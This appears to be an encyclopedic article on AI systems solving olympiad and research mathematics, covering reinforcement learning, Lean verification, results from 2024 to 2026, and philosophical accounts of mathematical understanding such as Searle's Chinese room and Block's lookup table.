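# Testing whether AI understands the olympiad and research mathematics it solves

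## Olympiad and research problems, and how AI systems solve them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve mathematical problems ranging from school contests to research. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. In 2024 the best of them reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. People still disagree about whether the systems understand the mathematics they produce. The disagreement depends partly on what kind of problem a system solved, what it had to submit, and how it arrived at the solution.

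### Olympiad problems, held-back problems and open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was first held in 1959. Contestants attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. In 2024 a gold medal required at least 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants won one, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Only five contestants solved the hardest problem that year.

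The people who choose an olympiad problem already have a solution, which needs no university mathematics and which a strong contestant can find within hours. A contestant who knows this and has filled five pages with algebra, with no end in sight, can reasonably conclude that there is a trick and go back to look for it. After the contest, the problems and their solutions circulate on the web and can enter the training data of later models, so an old olympiad paper is a weaker test of a model than a new one.

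A held-back problem is a research question that its authors have answered without making the answer public. The solver knows that a solution exists, but not how long it is or which branch of mathematics it draws on. The authors can compare a submission with their own proof. A model cannot have read that proof, although it may well have read closely related papers.

An open problem has no known solution when an attempt on it begins. The statement may be false, or true but out of reach of every known method, and whoever checks a claimed solution has nothing to compare it with. Open problems vary enormously in difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes one that Yurii Nesterov posed in 1983, which asked whether a method he had devised for finding the lowest point of a function always converges. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles,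 settled it in 2025 after some days of work with ChatGPT, and judged the proof neither very creative nor very complicated. Mathematicians expected far more of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao, also of UCLA, as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution seems to require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields.

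### Answers and proofs

The sums of odd numbers show how an answer differs from a proof. From 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, one can correctly guess that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A proof has to cover every *n*. The formula holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for the first *n* odd numbers, then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it also holds for *n* + 1, and therefore for every *n*.

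A final-answer test marks only the number or expression at the end, so a correct guess earns the same mark as a proof. Proof grading checks whether the whole written argument is valid. Final-answer tests are popular because a program can compare two numbers instantly, while a proof needs an expert or another model to read it. *MathArena* (2025), which introduced a benchmark built on newly held competitions, criticised the common benchmarks for leaving out proof writing. MathArena uses both methods. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena*, the benchmark checks the final answer where there is one, and judges grade written proofs criterion by criterion.

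The IMO has always required full arguments, and in research the answer alone is often worth very little. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the value of a solution confirming it would lie in the proof.

### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. It is trained on a huge body of text. Given a passage up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the settings slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training thus reduces the average of −log *p*(next token | text so far). After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including mathematical text.

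This first stage favours likely text, and a false step in a proof can look much like a true one. Google DeepMind cautioned that systems that work in ordinary language can produce plausible but incorrect steps.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, addresses correctness more directly by adjusting a model according to a reward for its output. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can verify, such as mathematical problems. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that its reward came from fixed rules based on whether the answer matched the known one (or the code ran correctly) and whether the output followed the required format.

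The procedure, known as group relative policy optimization, goes roughly as follows. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of sixteen attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, then moves on to the next problem. The difficulty of the problems matters because there is nothing to learn from the comparison if all sixteen attempts fail or all succeed.

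Although nobody grades the steps before the final answer, the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes before answering, changed during training. The model began to check its results, try other methods, and interrupt itself with phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that these habits appeared without anyone having programmed them, and credits hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. Rewards based on the final answer favour whatever trace tends to end in a correct one. They do not test whether the argument in the trace is valid, or whether it describes the computation that took place inside the network.

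Longer traces also use more computing time, and the extra time improves results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reasoning systems that generate and compare several answers within the trace before giving a final one. It shows that one model's results on contest mathematics and doctoral-level science questions improved substantially as the computing time per question grew.

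### What a harness adds

When Ryu worked on Nesterov's problem, ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs that contained useful, correct steps. He checked each attempt, kept those steps and put them into the next prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. A harness is software that automates this sort of work. It calls a model many times, divides a problem into parts, passes the output of one call to another for criticism, and discards what fails.

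In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the software around the language model works very differently from a conversation. The model, Gemini, writes short programs that construct mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points. The system then evolves these programs towards better solutions, much as a genetic algorithm does. Tao and three other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, equalled it in 36, and fell short in eight.

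Credit for such a success belongs to the whole system, including the model, the software, the computing budget and any people who intervened. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that evaluators assess the complete workflow and record its tools, resources and human interventions. Without this record, readers cannot tell whether the model found a proof on its first attempt or happened to pass the filter on its thousandth.

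### Formal proof and Lean

The most reliable filter is a computer check of the proof. Proofs in journals use ordinary language and skip steps that an expert reader can supply. A formal proof states every step in a language with exact rules, so a program can check it. Lean is both a programming language for writing such proofs and the software that checks them, a combination that mathematicians call a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura released it as open-source code in 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), and for several years it had only a small group of users.

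A very short Lean theorem looks like this:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The line names the theorem, introduces *n* as a natural number, and states that *n* + 0 = *n*. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here the single word `rfl`, which suffices when both sides are equal by definition. Real proofs run to hundreds or thousands of lines and use earlier results from Mathlib, a shared library. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn.

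Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that may itself contain bugs. Users can therefore export a proof and run it through other checkers, written separately in the hope that no two share the same bug. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good enough at finding such bugs in 2026 to lead to a brief run of discoveries, and that Lean's developers responded with more checkers and with checkers that are proved correct.

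Lean can check an AI system's finished proofs, and it can also supply the reward during training. Google DeepMind used it for training with AlphaProof. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements, and AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of them in Lean. Each proof that Lean verified was used to strengthen the model for harder problems. AlphaProof's reward depended on the entire proof, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded on mathematical problems for matching the answer.

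Writing Lean by hand is slow, and until recently few mathematicians did it. In February 2026, Taylor, who had taken about ten hours of classes, and a collaborator began using language models to write the code. Within a month, they had two of their research papers in Lean.

A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Jiang and colleagues stress that the statement may still not mean what its author intended, and that the result may not be new or important.

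### Results from 2024 to 2026

- In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, at the top of the silver range, after people had translated the problems into formal language and with up to three days of computing for some of them.
- In July 2025 a version of Gemini scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, as Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported.
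- In February 2026 AI systems solved more than half of the ten research questions in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, with varying amounts of human help.
- In May 2026 a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- In July 2026 models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks on the IMO problems, which seven of the 666 human contestants also did, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.
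- On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, written out in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, an event that Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recorded the next day.
- In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).
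- On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

### From solved problems to understanding

When a student solves a hard olympiad problem, a teacher usually concludes that the student understands the mathematics in it. This conclusion is sound because teachers know that students have read a limited number of solutions, work alone for a few hours, and can nearly always do easier exercises related to the hard problems they solve.

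Little of this carries over to a language model. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that practically no trained person would make so many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. He was describing conversations with models older than those behind the autumn 2026 results. But Williams, writing after the Riemann proof, still thought the ability behind it might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model might solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding.

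A model that solves an open problem cannot have simply recalled the solution, because there was no existing proof to memorise. It may still have found the proof through a very long search in which a harness or proof checker discarded the failures, or by combining known techniques in a new way without being able to explain the point of the combination or use it elsewhere. Some changes that raise scores, such as allowing more attempts and more computing time, also make the search explanation more plausible.

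The question is what one can infer about a system's understanding from the problems it has solved. Even perfect scores would not answer it, because a score measures only whether the solutions are correct, and the disagreement is about how the system found them and what else it can do with the mathematics in them.

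## What it means to understand a piece of mathematics

Mathematicians distinguish between checking that a proof is correct and understanding it. Understanding has received much less attention than checking, which logicians have studied in great detail. The philosophers who have tried to define understanding disagree about whether a machine could have it, and therefore about what to test for. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to try their definitions on.

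### Euclid's proof

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Take any finite list of primes *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, multiply them together and add one:

*N* = *p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ₙ + 1

Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime *q* divides *N*. Dividing *N* by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so *q* is not on the list. Every finite list of primes is therefore incomplete.

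A student can recite this proof and still believe that *N* itself is always prime. The mistake is easy to make because the first five values of *N* are prime: 2 + 1 = 3, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, and then 211 and 2311. But the sixth is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30031 = 59 × 509. The proof is still valid because it needs only a prime factor of *N* that is missing from the list, and both 59 and 509 are missing.

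Someone who understands the proof can also adapt it. Every odd prime has the form 4*k* + 1 or 4*k* + 3. To show that there are infinitely many of the form 4*k* + 3, take a list of such primes and let *N* = 4*p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ₙ − 1, which has the form 4*k* + 3 too. Its prime factors are odd, and they cannot all have the form 4*k* + 1, because multiplying such numbers only gives more of them:

(4*a* + 1)(4*b* + 1) = 4(4*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1

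So *N* has a prime factor of the form 4*k* + 3, and no prime on the list divides *N*. If the list is 3, 7 and 11, for example, then *N* is 923 = 13 × 71, and 71 is a new prime of the form 4*k* + 3.

The same adaptation fails for 4*k* + 1. If the list contains only 5, then 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors have the form 4*k* + 3. The product of two such numbers has the form 4*k* + 1, so *N* may have no prime factor of that form. There are infinitely many primes of the form 4*k* + 1, but the proof needs a different number, such as (2*p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ₙ)² + 1, and the fact that every odd prime factor of *x*² + 1 has the form 4*k* + 1.

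### Reliability, the machine's understanding and people's understanding

Discussions of AI and mathematics often conflate a system's reliability, its own understanding, and the understanding people gain from its output. Reliability is the share of its answers or proofs that are correct. A simple program that tests whether a number is prime can be perfectly reliable, but hardly anyone would say it understands primes.

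A book can teach a proof without understanding it, as printed copies of Euclid's *Elements* have done for centuries. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, observes that chatbots asked for a proof often give answers that are slightly wrong but still useful, as Ernest Ryu found when he worked on Nesterov's problem with ChatGPT. A correct proof, however, may teach people very little. William Thurston gave this as the reason for the unease over the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem.

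In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish understanding *in* language models from understanding *with* them. They add that the two are linked, since what people can understand with a model depends partly on how much understanding there is in it. Euclid's *Elements* suggests that the link is fairly loose, because people have learned geometry from it even though a book understands nothing. Unlike a model, though, a book has an author who understood the subject.

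One can measure a system's reliability by marking its work, and people's understanding by testing them. Measuring the system's own understanding requires some view of what understanding is.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The logician Avigad defines mathematical understanding as having abilities that enable someone to reason successfully. He describes reasoning as a series of steps towards a goal, in which one recalls a fact, introduces an object or draws a conclusion. Each step has so many options that someone choosing without guidance would soon get lost, and understanding provides that guidance.

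His example is the algebraic concept of a group, a set with a way of multiplying its elements that obeys certain rules. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand groups will probably list things the student can do, such as state the definition, recognise and produce examples, tell different types of group apart, and apply theorems about them. The list is open-ended and depends on the context, since people expect more of an expert than of a student. For Euclid's proof, a reasonable list would include explaining why 30031 is no counterexample, finding the version for primes of the form 4*k* + 3, and identifying the step that fails for primes of the form 4*k* + 1.

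Avigad argues that a theory of understanding can leave aside how brains, computer programs or communities of mathematicians implement these abilities, so a machine can be credited with understanding on the same terms as a person. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The mark of understanding*, also argue that abilities are the proper mark of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), written with language models in mind, proposes a general framework that evaluators can adapt to different subjects by changing the questions, answers and explanations.

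The weakness of this approach is that nobody has settled which abilities matter or how many are enough. Avigad also treats an ability as more structured than a record of correct answers, with one ability drawing on others. Adding long numbers, for instance, depends on being able to add single digits and keep track of their places.

### Understanding a proof as reconstructing its plan

Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, give a more exact definition, though only for proofs. They say a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct the plan underlying it. They start from a remark by Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know both whether each step of a proof is correct and why the steps come in this order and not another.

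A plan in this sense is a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. Each intention branches into more specific ones, until only single inferences are left to carry out. Reconstructing the plan means recovering the tree and reproducing, by one's own reasoning, the decision behind each branching.

In Euclid's proof, the root intention is to find a prime outside the list. It branches into finding a number above 1 that no listed prime divides, taking a prime factor of that number, and inferring that this factor is new. The proof uses the product plus one because it needs a number that no listed prime divides. Every listed prime divides the product, so none of them divides the product plus one. A reader who sees this will also see that subtracting 1 usually works too. The version for primes of the form 4*k* + 3 needs one more branch, to guarantee a prime factor of that form, and that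 branch fails for 4*k* + 1.

Hamami and Morris test their definition on a proof that is easy to check but hard to understand, James McKay's very short 1959 proof of Cauchy's theorem. The theorem states that if a prime *p* divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of solutions of *x*ᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of *p*. McKay counts, in two ways, all sequences of *p* group elements whose product is 1. A reader can verify every line without seeing why anyone would think of those sequences.

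McKay's introduction gives the missing explanation by starting with *p* = 2. Each row of the group's multiplication table contains exactly one 1. The 1s off the diagonal come in pairs, because *ab* = 1 implies *ba* = 1. So if the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal, which is the number of solutions of *x*² = 1, is also even. The sequences of *p* elements extend this idea from pairs to any prime, and readers who know this can think of using them on their own.

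The definition allows for degrees of understanding, since a person may have reconstructed only part of the tree, and an examiner can find the missing part. The student who thinks that *N* is always prime is missing the branch about taking a prime factor.

Hamami and Morris's definition also separates understanding a proof from producing one. They accept that people sometimes find proofs partly by luck or from a faulty plan, and that later readers may understand a proof much better than its author did. They apply the same reasoning to an AI system's proof, for which a reader can construct a rational plan whether or not the system had one. So on their definition, producing a correct proof is not enough to show that an AI system understands it.

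### Seeing why a theorem is true

Mathematicians often say that one proof explains a theorem while another merely establishes it. The philosopher Mark Steiner drew this distinction in 1978 and began a long debate about what makes a proof explanatory. Avigad illustrates it with a theorem about numbers that are the sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². The product of two such numbers is always another one, and here 65 = 8² + 1². One proof is a single line of algebra:

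(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

If two integers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. One proof uses the identity (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)². Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out both sides, but this leaves the result rather mysterious. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. The norm of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, which proves the theorem. Avigad reports that this proof typically produces an "aha moment" in people when they first see it, and a warm feeling even in experts.

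Such feelings are hard to use as a criterion, especially for a machine. In *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding*, D'Alessandro and Lehet (2022) define a piece of mathematics as explanatory if and only if it produces an appropriate type of understanding. They criticise an earlier version of this view by Matthew Inglis and Juan-Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who identify such understanding with having detailed cognitive schemas (organised structures of knowledge in the mind). D'Alessandro and Lehet propose instead that it comes from meeting specific explanatory objectives.

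Defining understanding as having an explanation would be circular if an explanation is whatever produces understanding, so the definition has to rest on the objectives. For Euclid's proof, one objective might be to say why the method works for primes of the form 4*k* + 3 but fails for those of the form 4*k* + 1. The answer lies in how numbers of each form multiply, and a tester can ask for it without knowing whether anyone felt they understood.

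### Understanding as a grasp of meaning

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that the ability to answer questions, however good, is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. People outside ask questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not by itself sufficient for understanding.

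The man in Searle's room lacks intentionality in Chinese, the property of thoughts being about something. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no semantics, an interpretation of those symbols. A computer may print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2", but it does not know that "4" means 4. The argument would be the same if the questions were about Euclid's proof and the rules produced perfect answers about 30031.

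The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rules and paper could understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and would still not know that a story was about hamburgers. Some defenders of the objection reply that a second subsystem inside him understands Chinese. Searle objects that the only grounds for believing in this subsystem are the correct inputs and outputs, and whether these are sufficient is what the two sides dispute. His opponents can also accuse him of assuming his conclusion, because he takes the man's own lack of understanding as proof that nothing else in him understands.

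Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He claimed that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, which a program does not reproduce, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. The comparison is less convincing for mathematics, because a simulated calculation does give the result, and a proof of Euclid's theorem is a proof whether a person or a program wrote it. Searle could accept this and still deny that the machine knows what the proof is about.

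*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) defines mathematical understanding as an intellectual grasp of an organised body of ideas, clear enough to permit meaningful questioning. It adds that understanding is always *of* something, and that the mere existence of well-organised information is not understanding.

### Accounts written for language models

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of these specialists, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed.

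Some sceptics argued that words get their meaning from experience. A model can use the word "tickle", but it has never felt one. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where no sensation corresponds to the word "prime" and people, too, learn the concept through definitions, examples and proofs.

Tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which a model had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct choice. When they removed such clues from the data, BERT did little better than chance. People who do well on such a test have probably followed the argument, but a model may have learned a statistical shortcut that no person would notice.

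Mitchell and Krakauer associate human understanding with compact concepts that help people predict, generalise and explain. They leave open whether language models form similar concepts, whether it is a mistake to ask if such systems understand at all, and whether enormous numbers of correlations could amount to a new, non-human kind of understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz try to answer by looking inside the models. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

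- Conceptual understanding, in which a model has one internal representation for many appearances of the same thing. For primes, this would be a representation that becomes active whether a text uses the English word, the German word or the definition.
- State-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects such representations into facts and can update them. This fits mathematics awkwardly, because mathematical facts do not change. The nearest equivalent might be a stored fact such as 59 × 509 = 30031.
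- Principled understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces a collection of memorised cases. Their main example is a small network that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic and later developed a general method for them.

They find evidence of all three in language models, alongside cruder mechanisms such as memorised text and shallow rules of thumb. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task, instead of whether language models in general understand. A model might have a general method for adding numbers but have only memorised the text of Euclid's proof. Searle would not count even the general method as understanding, because he would regard it as more symbol manipulation.

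### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He rejects the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His well-known example is a machine that stores a good reply to every question anyone could ask and answers by looking up the question in a table. Block holds that this machine has that capacity but is not intelligent.

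A large enough lookup table would give perfect answers about 30031, the primes of the form 4*k* + 3 and the argument's failure for 4*k* + 1. It would still lack principled understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, because nothing in it connects one answer with another. It also would not have reconstructed the plan of Euclid's proof, although it could print a flawless description of it. Avigad's verdict is less clear, because the table has the ability if an ability is just success over a range of questions, but not if abilities must build on one another, as in his example of addition. It is hard to require that structure while ignoring, as he proposes, how a system implements its abilities.

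Block's conclusion does not require intelligent machines to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says that calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami rejects Block's argument because he thinks the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

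Nobody could build the full table. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10²⁹⁵ possible questions of 200 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that answers a wide range of new questions must use something far more compact. Block's machine shows that good answers do not logically guarantee understanding, but they can still be strong evidence of it when the questions are too varied for anyone to have stored the answers. Partial tables are a more realistic problem, because a model may have memorised many published solutions and a test of familiar problems would not reveal this.

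The Chinese room differs from Block's machine because Searle allows it to run any program. For Beckmann and Queloz, whether the room understands would depend on its rule book. If the book only lists questions and answers, the room is no better than Block's machine. But a book with a compact method that covers every list of primes would give the room something resembling principled understanding, even though the man following the rules is unaware of it.

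### The brute-force prover and the mathematician without proofs

A brute-force prover generates every string of symbols in order of length, runs each through a proof checker, and stops when one proves the required statement. It reports only correct proofs and will eventually find one if one exists, though for most interesting theorems this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Given unlimited time, this program could prove more than any mathematician who has ever lived, but it has none of the guidance that Avigad means by understanding. After finding Euclid's proof, it would start its search for the 4*k* + 3 version from the shortest string again, whereas a person who understands Euclid's proof could find that version in a few minutes. A useful measure of understanding is therefore how much work one solution saves on the next. This measure also applies to real systems such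 as AlphaProof, which combine search with a trained network that suggests promising steps.

People can still learn from brute force. *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (Avigad, 2023) discusses computer-assisted results in geometry and contrasts the computational understanding they provide with the conceptual understanding mathematicians usually seek.

The opposite case is a mathematician who discovers true results but cannot prove them. Srinivasa Ramanujan came close. In 1913 he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, nearly all without proofs. Many were correct and new to Hardy, but some claims about primes were false. Avigad counts looking for patterns and making conjectures as part of mathematical reasoning, so on his account this mathematician understands a good deal. Hamami and Morris's definition does not apply, because there is no proof to understand.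 For Searle, the mathematician knows what the formulas mean, but the brute-force prover does not, no matter how many theorems it proves.

This mathematician would score very highly on a final-answer test but get almost no marks under proof grading. With no time limit, the brute-force prover would get a perfect score under proof grading. Neither kind of marking measures understanding directly, and they fail in different cases.

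### Which accounts can be tested

If understanding is an ability, an examiner can test it by changing the problem, asking what would happen if an assumption were dropped, or asking for an example. Hamami and Morris's definition suggests asking why a step is in a proof, or removing the step and asking for the proof to be repaired. The literature on explanation suggests asking why a method works in one case and fails in a similar one. All these tests rely on behaviour, so Block's machine could in theory pass them, and Beckmann and Queloz would also want to examine the mechanism inside the model.

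Searle's argument rules out any behavioural test of understanding, since the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. Examining the program would not help either, because Searle holds that no program is sufficient for understanding. The successes of AI systems in mathematics since 2024 are therefore not evidence for or against his view. Someone who accepts it can still test how well a system adapts a proof, but will take the result to show only what the system can do.

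For the accounts that allow behavioural tests, the choice of question matters a great deal. Many textbooks point out that 30031 is not prime, so a model that says this may only have read it. A less familiar question is whether Euclid's method also works for primes of the form 5*k* + 4. It fails for the prime 19, because 5 × 19 − 1 = 94 = 2 × 47, and neither factor has the form 5*k* + 4. The method works for 4*k* + 3 because odd primes leave a remainder of either 1 or 3 on division by 4, and numbers that leave 1 always multiply to another number that leaves 1. Division by 5 allows more remainders, and two numbers that leave 2 have a product that leaves 4. A solver who has learned only to multiply and subtract one will wrongly answer that the method works, since 4 is one less than 5, just as 3 is one less than 4.

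## The argument from solving hard problems to understanding

The most familiar argument that AI systems understand mathematics starts from the difficulty of the problems they have solved. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system solves problems that are hard and new to it.
2. In people, such success requires understanding.
3. No rival explanation accounts for the system's success equally well.
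4. So the system probably understands the mathematics.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Like a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms, its conclusion is only probable and can change with new evidence.

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* to argue more broadly that current language models have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people infer understanding in others from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads to verify it. They think the same should apply to machines. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they sort the evidence into three tiers and put gold-medal olympiad performance in the middle one, below revolutionary scientific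 discoveries.

### How hard and how new the problems were

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems. Both models solved the first five problems and got nothing for the sixth. Of the 630 human contestants, 72 won gold medals, for which they needed at least 35 points, and only six fully solved problem 6, according to Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

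In an announcement that appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote that olympiad problems demand a new level of "sustained creative thinking". He estimated that top human solvers need about 100 minutes for an olympiad problem and about one minute for a problem in MATH, an older benchmark.

The research organisation Epoch AI was less impressed. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had suggested looking for signs of creative problem-solving instead of the colour of the medal. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the choice of problems had left little chance of seeing any. It used the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team:

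| Problem | Field | Rating | Epoch AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight solves it |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long and uninteresting work |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Very hard; needs creativity and abstraction |

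An earlier version of DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50. Solving five of the six problems therefore showed no new ability, and failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each model could submit only one solution per problem and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

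Problem 6 is easy to state. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4048 tiles, but the minimum is 2112. Neither model found this number or a proof.

Problem 1, the easiest for people, gave the models more trouble than its rating suggests. In it, *n* lines must cover a triangle of points with *n* points on each side, and contestants must find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. When *n* is at least 4, one line must run along a side, because the boundary contains 3*n* − 3 points and *n* lines that don't run along a side cover at most 2*n* of them. Removing that side leaves the same problem with *n* − 1 lines, and repeating this step reduces the problem to *n* = 3. Evan Chen's solution makes the reduction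 in one sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that they lack the spatial intuition to see that a smaller triangle of the same shape remains.

Davis and Marcus noticed something similar in problem 2, where OpenAI's model replaced the geometry with more than 300 lines of algebra. They thought this might reflect a limit in its understanding, although DeepMind's model gave a classical geometric proof. Human contestants also use algebra when they cannot find a geometric proof, and they receive full marks if the algebra is correct.

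Mathematicians had further doubts about comparing the models with the contestants. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University objected that models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution. Terence Tao warned against comparing models with one another or with people unless someone other than the competing companies had set the test conditions. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that DeepMind had also given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on olympiad problems.

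The marking also drew complaints. OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its solutions, while DeepMind reported that IMO coordinators, the officials who decide contestants' marks, had graded its solutions. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot, without the usual discussion among markers. *IMO 2025* (2025) adds that the contest varies too much from year to year to compare old and new models exactly. These objections concern the fairness of the comparison and do not show that any of the ten published proofs was wrong.

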